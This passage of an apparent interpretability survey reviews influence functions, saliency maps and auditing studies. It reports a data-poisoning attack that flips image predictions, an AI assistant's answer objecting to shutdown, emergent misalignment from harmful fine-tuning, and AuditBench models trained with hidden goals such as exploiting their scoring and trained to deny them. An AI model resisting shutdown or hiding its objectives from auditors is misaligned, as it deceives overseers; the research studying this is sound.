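In another experiment, Koh and Liang planted the cause of an error and tested whether influence scores would reveal it. The task was to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these predictions, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

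Koh and Liang also compared two models that had correctly classified the same photograph of a fish. The first, a support vector machine, compared photographs pixel by pixel. Its most helpful training images had pixel values close to those of the test image, and photographs of dogs that were similarly close mostly counted against "fish". The second was Inception v3 with only its last layer retrained. Its two most helpful training images shared distinctive features of a clownfish, and some photographs of dogs also helped. The influence scores show that the two models reached the same answer from different examples. But Koh and Liang identified the clownfish features by looking at the images, so that part of the explanation is only plausible.

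Finally, they used the scores to attack the network through its training data. They changed training images too slightly for anyone to see, then retrained the last layer. An ordinary adversarial example instead changes the image being classified. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction. Altering ten was enough for all but one of the 591.

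### Influence in language models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each question and answer, they searched at least 10 million passages from the training text for those that most increased the probability of the answer.

Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage accounted for an answer. On their scale, a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a passage would make the answer about 1.1 times as probable. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight questions they plotted had a passage with a score above 1. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. They concluded that the models had learned these answers from many passages together rather than memorising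 a few.

The most influential training passages differed between small and large models. In one test answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, but were about subjects such as bishops and coalition governments. For the largest, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same exchange in larger models.

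A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For example, for a question about the first president of the United States, a passage that named George Washington before mentioning his office would have little influence.

Some of these findings depend on examples that the researchers selected. They usually set aside passages whose influence came from only a few words, because these often seemed irrelevant, though they couldn't tell whether the passages' influence scores were errors or real effects. For a programming question, they showed the third-ranked of the remaining passages for the largest model because they found it interesting.

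The calculations also left out each network's attention layers. The answers about shutdown came from a larger model that had been further trained as an assistant, while the scores described smaller models before that training. Grosse and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how a model became able to give an answer, not of why the finished assistant gave it.

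## Do influence scores predict what happens when the training data change?

An influence score predicts how a network's outputs would change if it were trained on different data. Researchers can check this prediction by changing the training data, retraining the network and comparing the outputs. The result depends on how many examples they remove, which weights they start retraining from, and how much two training runs differ by chance.

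### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets S₁ to S_M of the training data and trains networks on each. For one test example, the actual result f(S) is the average output of the networks trained on S. The predicted result is the sum of the influence scores τᵢ of the examples in S. The LDS compares the two rankings:

LDS = Spearman correlation between Σ_{i in S} τᵢ and f(S), over the subsets S₁ to S_M

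Suppose four X-rays A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1 for a patient's grade 4 logit. Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of 6, 5, 1 and 0 for AB, AC, BD and CD. If networks trained on these subsets give logits of 2.0, 2.3, 0.9 and 0.4, only the top two are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the LDS, because it depends only on the order of the predictions and the logits.

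Like a datamodel, the LDS can miss a shortcut that the network learns from many examples, because every random half of the data contains enough of the 1,000 tagged X-rays for the network to learn it. A method that gave all 1,000 a high score could even get a lower LDS than one that gave them zero, because the number of tagged X-rays varies a little between subsets and the method would predict changes in the network's output that don't happen.

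### Early doubts

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi removed single training examples and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. They began with Iris, a small set of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened a layer from 8 units to 50, and fell considerably in networks with eight layers. In one small network, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty for large weights during training, and 0.51 without it.

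They then tested image classifiers trained with weight decay. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a middling loss. The networks are listed roughly in order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
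|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A correlation based on 40 removals is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so the small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to ResNet50 is clear. Koh and Liang had used a small network of this kind to show that the method works on a deep network.

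On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining itself was unreliable. To save time, Basu and colleagues continued from the trained weights for two more passes through the data instead of starting from scratch. Doing this without removing any images changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. No method could have predicted the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million when retraining alone changed the loss that much.

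### Five reasons for the mismatch

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence functions and retraining into five parts.

One source of error is called the warm-start gap. The influence formula describes small changes to the trained weights, while retraining usually starts from random ones. Suppose a model has two weights. Example A requires them to add up to 2, and example B requires the first to be 2. Training on both from (0, 0) leads to (2, 0). Training on A alone from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and leads to (1, 1). But if training continues from (2, 0) without B, the weights don't change, because A is already satisfied. The influence of B is also zero, since its loss has no gradient at (2, 0), even though retraining from (0, 0) without B would make the first weight half as large.

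The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the weights near their trained values. The non-convergence gap exists because developers often stop training before it converges. For example, if a model is a single number θ and its 1,000 training values average 4, training might stop at θ = 3. Removing a value of 9 and continuing to train raises θ to 3.995. The extra training causes this rise, since θ would have reached 4 without the removal. The influence formula instead predicts a change of −0.006, which has the opposite sign but is a sensible estimate of the effect of removing the 9. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in such cases.

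The other two parts are real errors of approximation. Linearisation error arises because the formula extrapolates along a straight line, and solver error arises because software only approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that influence functions would give if these two errors vanished. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example z from a network with weights θ̂, it is the θ that minimises

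(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs for the training examples. D is the Bregman divergence, which for the loss ½(y − t)² is ½(y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the old output. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to θ̂. In the example with 1,000 values and no damping, the PBRF also moves θ by −0.006.

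To test this, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. For AlexNet trained on MNIST, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 with the effects of retraining from scratch, 0.58 with the effects of continued training and 0.99 with the PBRF. Across the five networks compared, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for retraining from scratch and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the two approximation errors in every task, including one with a small language model. In that task, stopping training early had the largest effect.

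Twenty random examples are a hard test for retraining, because most of them probably had little effect to detect. The formula is a linear approximation to the PBRF, so some of the close match between them is to be expected, but the experiment does show that the approximation is good. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can find mislabelled examples. It is less suited to determining whether the knee network would have learned the shortcut without a certain X-ray, because it penalises changes to the outputs for all the other tagged X-rays and so preserves what the network learned.

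Later work has continued to use their interpretation. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their scores in large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining to evaluate predictions for groups of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice. The two sets of experiments disagree about depth, as Bae and colleagues found no strong relation between a network's depth and any of the five parts. They also found that wider networks had less linearisation error. This is compatible with the earlier result on width because linearisation was not the main cause of the mismatch with retraining.

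### Two runs on the same data

Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single example. Suppose removing one X-ray lowers the average logit for grade 4 by 0.01, and logits vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher would need 20,000 runs with the X-ray and 20,000 without it to get a standard error half the size of the effect. If removing 100 such X-rays lowers the average logit by 1, two runs with them and two without give the same relative precision. This is one reason to test influence scores on large subsets.

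Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". A low correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining a few networks may reflect this noise more than the quality of the scores. They propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. One way is to train several networks on the full data, then shift each by the change that unrolled differentiation or an influence function predicts for it. The shifted outputs are a sample of what retrained networks should produce.

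Researchers can then compare the two distributions by their averages, variances, or Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every run gives a logit of 2 when a certain X-ray is in the training data, but half the runs give 1 and half give 3 when it is left out, the average is 2 in both cases, and only the variance and the Wasserstein distance show the effect. The ordinary LDS uses averages, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest versions of it for the other two measures.

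In a test on handwritten digits, researchers used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should make a prediction vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed that it did. In another, on the strength of concrete, the distribution predicted with influence functions was closer to that of the retrained networks than the original distribution was. These tests show that influence functions can predict the results of retraining when the comparison allows for random variation between runs. Both used small networks, so they do not show how well this works for a large language model.

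### Three meanings of "responsible"

Tests on language models often seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions of which training documents are responsible for an output. Suppose that 50 documents state an invented fact, and that a model already answers a question about it correctly after reading ten of them. All 50 are responsible if that means stating the fact, but mainly the first ten are if it means changing the output during training. A document that never mentions the fact might also have changed the output, by teaching the model the format of the question. Removing any one of the 50 would change almost nothing, because the model could learn the fact from the other 49.

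Checking whether a method retrieves documents that state the fact tests whether it can find the source of that information. To find out what changed the output, a researcher needs a record of the training run, and to find out what would change if documents were missing, she has to train without them. The doctor might want any of these answers. The X-rays with the initials show where the shortcut could have come from, but to repair the network she needs to know which group of X-rays to remove.

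### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to test whether influence scores find the documents that state a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on facts that could not have been in its earlier training. In one task, documents in various styles taught the model that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and the test question used a format that none of those documents had. In the other, documents taught made-up rules for sending objects to one of several queues. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N.

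On the function task with 50 facts, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents in the same format as the test question but about an irrelevant function, and TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. On the rules task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a formula that search engines use to match words, did well throughout.

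The task was easy for word matching because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in earlier benchmarks BM25 sometimes beat influence functions and sometimes lost to them. The gradient methods still failed on this task, and Yu and colleagues traced the failure to individual tokens.

The cause is the factor (1 − p) from the previous section, which shrinks the gradient of a token that the model predicts with a high probability p. Yu and colleagues remove it by replacing the ordinary loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

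gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

If p is 0.99 for the token that states the fact and 0.2 for an ordinary word, the factors are 0.01 and 0.8. Averaging over the document then makes the fact token's contribution even smaller.

In a hypothetical document of 100 tokens, the key token has a score of 10 before the factor applies, and the other 99 have random scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the ordinary loss, the key token adds 10 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.001 to the document's average, while random variation in the other tokens shifts that average by about 0.04. With log-odds, the key token adds 0.1 and the variation is about 0.05. If only the ten highest-scoring tokens count, a document with the key token averages about 1.8 and one without it about 0.9, so the two are easy to tell apart.

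The benchmark showed the same pattern. On the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all settings, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. On the rules task, the combination moved one relevant document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12 by giving weight to the words for the outcome instead of the names of the objects.

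These gains are in retrieving documents that state the fact. When 50 documents state it, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so a method that perfectly predicted the effects of single removals might also have poor recall. The words that the new loss favours are often the answer itself, which makes the corrected scores somewhat more like word matching. The benchmark covers only one-token answers.

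Yu and colleagues therefore also tested removal on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight different random seeds, and measured the drop in accuracy. At the largest number of removals, changing the loss function raised the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Making both changes raised it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the product of gradients. Selecting the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points. These results are good evidence for influence scores, because the model became less accurate on the facts when it was retrained without the highest-ranked documents.

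### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Facts may be easier to trace to training data than general habits are. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that it can't reliably answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four language models with one to seven billion parameters by their influence on 300 such refusals. They selected the highest-scoring 2.5% of examples, the lowest-scoring 2.5%, and random sets of the same size. For each set, they retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers but keeping the questions. They kept the training data in the same order each time.

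If the influence scores were right, deleting the highest-ranked training examples should make a model abstain less, and deleting the lowest-ranked should make it abstain more. Neither deleting examples nor giving them extra weight reliably had the expected effect. The changes in abstention were small and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples' answers as refusals consistently raised abstention, and rewriting them as direct answers lowered it. Both effects were larger than those of making the same changes to random examples.

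Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B, the largest of the four models. The table gives its scores on one set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behavior. The model scored 0.792 without any change to the data.

| Change to the data | Highest influence | Lowest influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
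| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse had the same effect as deleting those that supposedly taught it not to. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but in the last row, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the most influential ones. Choosing examples by influence made more of a difference on another benchmark, HarmBench, where rewriting random examples as compliance lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.631 and rewriting the highest-ranked ones lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

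The success of rewriting doesn't show that the original answers were responsible for anything. A new answer teaches the model something new, and Luo and colleagues say we shouldn't treat its effect as a test of the influence prediction. Many of the selected questions were unanswerable or nearly so, which made them well suited to teaching the model to abstain. The scores helped identify useful questions to rewrite, but this is different from predicting what happens when an example is removed from the training data.

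Luo and colleagues cite two earlier reports that influence functions often select examples little better than chance: *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (a July 2026 post by Lee, Rosser and colleagues). Redundancy could explain part of this. If thousands of other examples also teach a model when to refuse, deleting 2.5% of the data may change little, even if the deleted examples did influence the model.

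### Tracing a concept

A score for one output can also reflect details of that output that nobody cares about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a concept. They choose a direction v in a layer's activations a, from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder, and ask which training examples z affect the activation along it:

score = ∇(v · a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

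Apart from the sign, this is the usual influence formula with the activation along v in place of the test loss. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence, with a direction for "evil", pointed to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and oppression.

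Kowal and colleagues tested influence scores on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples contained something bad, such as insecure code or false medical advice. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-ranked, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing these examples lowered the ratings substantially, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model rated far more evil than one trained on the full dataset. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, but ordinary influence functions also worked.

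These results may differ from those of deleting examples of abstention because the datasets differ. Half of each dataset here was harmful by design, so a method that recognises harmful examples can remove much of the cause. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the examples that teach a habit are harder to separate from the rest.

Recognizing training examples that express a concept may be enough for some purposes. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions (1,161). Kowal and colleagues derive a much simpler score by replacing the Hessian and the other derivatives with identity matrices and leaving out the model's own answer. This gives v · a(z), the activation of the training example z along the concept's direction v. This vector filter took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed completely when the training examples were unlike the test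 questions, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

On real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, however, the vector filter did best. Training on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. The filter measures only whether the concept is present in the training text, not how each example changes the weights. A filter for the hospital's initials, like a probe for them, might also pick out severe arthritis, and removing those X-rays could make the knee network worse at recognising the disease.

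## Can people find a network's flaws with these explanations?

In one of the best-known successes of saliency maps, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier was recognising horses by a source tag that nobody had noticed in the photographs. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. One was a deep network and the other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both were accurate on test images. The deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's map was brightest over the tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

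Two interventions confirmed the shortcut that the map suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older model's prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call a model that relies on such a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

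The tag was common and easy to see, which made the flaw easier to find. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, someone who looks at the saliency maps for ten of them has an 89% chance of finding at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The deep network had a shortcut too, and the researchers missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the photographs. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with SpRAy, which computes the maps for a whole class and groups similar ones. It links similar maps in a graph and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from that graph. If the maps fall into four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are zero, so a large jump after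 the fourth suggests that the network uses four strategies.

Among the older model's maps for horses, SpRAy found one group that highlighted horses and riders, one that highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two that highlighted the tag (in upright and wide photographs). For the deep network's aeroplanes, it drew the researchers' attention to the image borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the output. SpRAy reduces the number of maps a person has to inspect, but someone still has to recognise that a highlighted border is a problem.

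### Planting the shortcut

Success stories don't show how often a method fails, so Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data and tested saliency maps, TCAV and influence scores on networks trained for the same tasks. The datasets were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays with Kellgren–Lawrence grades, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To one class in each dataset, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm that some networks relied on the planted signal (a score above 0.85) and that others, which they called normal, did not (below 0.1).

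The tests of the maps covered three situations. In the first, the user knows about the shortcut and can choose an image that contains it. If the network relies on the shortcut, the map should mark only the shortcut. In the second, the user doesn't know about the shortcut and may see only images without it. The map of a network that relies on the shortcut should then differ from that of a normal network, or the user will have no warning. In the third, the image contains the shortcut but the network is normal, so a map that marks the shortcut gives a false alarm.

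Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure from the randomisation tests. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives some of their results for knee X-rays. The "ideal" map marks only the planted signal.

| Method | Tag: reliant network against ideal | Tag: normal network against ideal | No tag: reliant against normal network | Blur: reliant network against ideal |
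|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at marking a known tag, although it had done badly in the randomisation tests. But its maps also resembled the ideal when the network ignored the tag. With SmoothGrad, the maps' similarity to the ideal hardly depended on whether the network used the tag (0.49 against 0.48). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71). So a doctor who sees a bright patch over the hospital's initials can't conclude that the network uses them.

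Some of these false alarms may come from the methods themselves. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and letters have many. With a black baseline, as used here, Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels, such as those in the letters.

SSIM counts two black patches as a perfect match, so an entirely black map would match the ideal everywhere except around the tag. A moderate score therefore doesn't prove that a map marked the tag. The difference in score between networks that rely on the tag and normal networks is more informative than either score alone, and for most methods it was small.

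When the images had no tag, the maps of reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar for three of the methods. This difference is hard to use as a warning, because two networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights can also have different maps, and a doctor usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut.

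No method scored above 0.35 for blur on any dataset, even when the people using it knew about the blur. Even a perfect map would be hard to interpret, because it would be bright over the background and a person would probably suspect the grass or the furniture before the blur.

Attention weights can fail to reveal a shortcut in text even when the shortcut is a visible word. Zhou and colleagues gave a set of reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model trained on these reviews was more than 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention.

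### Concepts and training images

TCAV did better than the maps at avoiding false alarms, according to Adebayo and colleagues. For the hand X-rays, they tested the planted signals along with parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They trained the linear model for each concept 100 times and compared the resulting scores for reliant and normal networks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

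D = max over s of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

Here F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of scores at or below s for the two networks. If 70% of one network's scores are at or below 0.6 but only 10% of the other's are, D is at least 0.6.

The scores for the tag and the stripes differed significantly between networks that relied on a planted signal and normal networks, but the scores for blur did not. When the researchers compared only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference for any of the planted signals. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a doctor who tested only the wrist and the joints would have had no sign that the network relied on the tag.

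ACE finds concepts automatically, but it doesn't reliably solve this problem. It first cuts images into segments, and if the tag shares a segment with part of the hand, ACE can't test the tag separately. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate, so the researchers first trained a linear model to imitate each network and tested influence scores on these models. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. For a test image with the planted signal, the models imitating networks that relied on the signal ranked more training images containing it among the most influential. To find the flaw this way, a user would therefore have to choose a test image with the signal and then notice the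 signal in the training images.

A ranking of training images by influence might also falsely reassure someone checking a network for flaws, because a faulty network could look better than a sound one. Researchers sometimes judge such a ranking by the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when a network relied on a planted signal, because all the training images with that signal belonged to one class.

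### Judging a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with one kind of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

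| Shown | No warning, normal network | No warning, reliant network | Warning, normal network | Warning, reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. The drop was statistically significant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and means doubt rather than rejection. With a warning, only TCAV lowered the median below 3.

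Some of the explanations were of some use to people who had received no warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was a point lower for the faulty classifiers than for the sound ones. With influential training images, the medians were the same. A person with a vague doubt might paste a tag onto other images and discover the fault. But the study doesn't show that people would do this, and a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure of what they noticed.

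### Recognising a wrong prediction

Deciding whether a single prediction is correct might be easier than finding a shortcut. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 members of the public. Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. A third of the available photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples, also with wrong labels.

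Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that gives the class a high score. Others saw a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the photograph's. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

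| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Maps helped people with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly. After Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match the real mix of easy and hard images, accuracy was 84.8% with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a map. But the map that ignored the classifier also helped, so people may have benefited from being shown the main object rather than from learning anything about the network.

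The nearest training images helped most on ImageNet, perhaps because people could see that a bird in the photograph looked nothing like the birds of the predicted species. In a smaller test, six researchers who saw the nearest images averaged 76.7% and five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. The nearest images aren't necessarily the ones an influence method would choose.

For dogs, nearest images gave the best results on ordinary photographs (82.9%) but made people more likely to accept the wrong labels of adversarial ones. The nearest images typically showed dogs of a wrong but almost identical breed, and people who weren't dog experts couldn't tell the difference.

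*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations make wrong predictions believable. The paper reports 19 studies with a total of 950 participants. In one, people saw a Grad-CAM map for a prediction of a bird's species and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

These figures mean that being convinced by a map was almost worthless as evidence. If a network is right 80% of the time, the chance that a prediction is right, given that a person found it convincing, is

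0.8 × 0.724 / (0.8 × 0.724 + 0.2 × 0.672) = 0.81

The person's approval raises the probability only from 80% to 81%.

In a second task, participants saw maps for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The maps could still have been faithful, because a faithful map of a mistaken network wouldn't necessarily point to the correct species. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked which species the network had chosen. When it was wrong, people identified its choice 53.6% of the time, so the maps contained some information about the network.

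They also tested BagNet, a network that makes a map of the evidence for each class, adds up the evidence in each map, and predicts the class with the largest total. People only needed to choose the map with the most red to find the network's prediction, but they succeeded just 50.4% of the time for correctly classified birds. BagNet's maps are faithful by design, so people had trouble reading them. Maps for similar classes may look too much alike.

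HIVE included two networks that compare parts of an image with typical parts from the training data. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that, when testing these networks, HIVE hid the activation values, separated the parts by class and asked for overly fine ratings. These objections don't affect the Grad-CAM results. In all the studies, participants preferred a model with explanations. They said they would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

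Kim and colleagues describe a different test, used by Fel, Colin and colleagues. People saw a network's predictions with explanations, then had to predict its answers for new images without explanations. The test measures whether people have learned how the network behaves, as the tests of feature visualisation did for single units. People also can't score well just by judging which explanation looks best.

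Researchers often use an easier test, checking whether a map marks the object that a person has outlined. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of three such scores had a correlation above 0.22 with people's accuracy. On medical images, maps can mark the right place and still differ in faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant breast scan for which every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist who compared the maps with the lesion would have approved all of them. Yet the methods' deletion scores over the whole test set differed widely.

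### Auditing language models

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models by training them to have a hidden habit and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The same people can't repeat such an experiment because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, so their results are only indirect evidence of what would help a person.

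Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the habit from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the habit, either by imitating answers that revealed nothing or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining each habit with each pair of training methods produced 56 models. An agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its habit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

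With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The best tools used prompts written by a second language model and didn't examine the target's internals. The agent used these varied prompts to make the target continue raw text (58.0% of audits succeeded), write the user's next message (53.2%) or complete an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%). When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

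Tools that used the model's activations helped only on the easiest targets. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models given the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were one of the two most useful tools in this group. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

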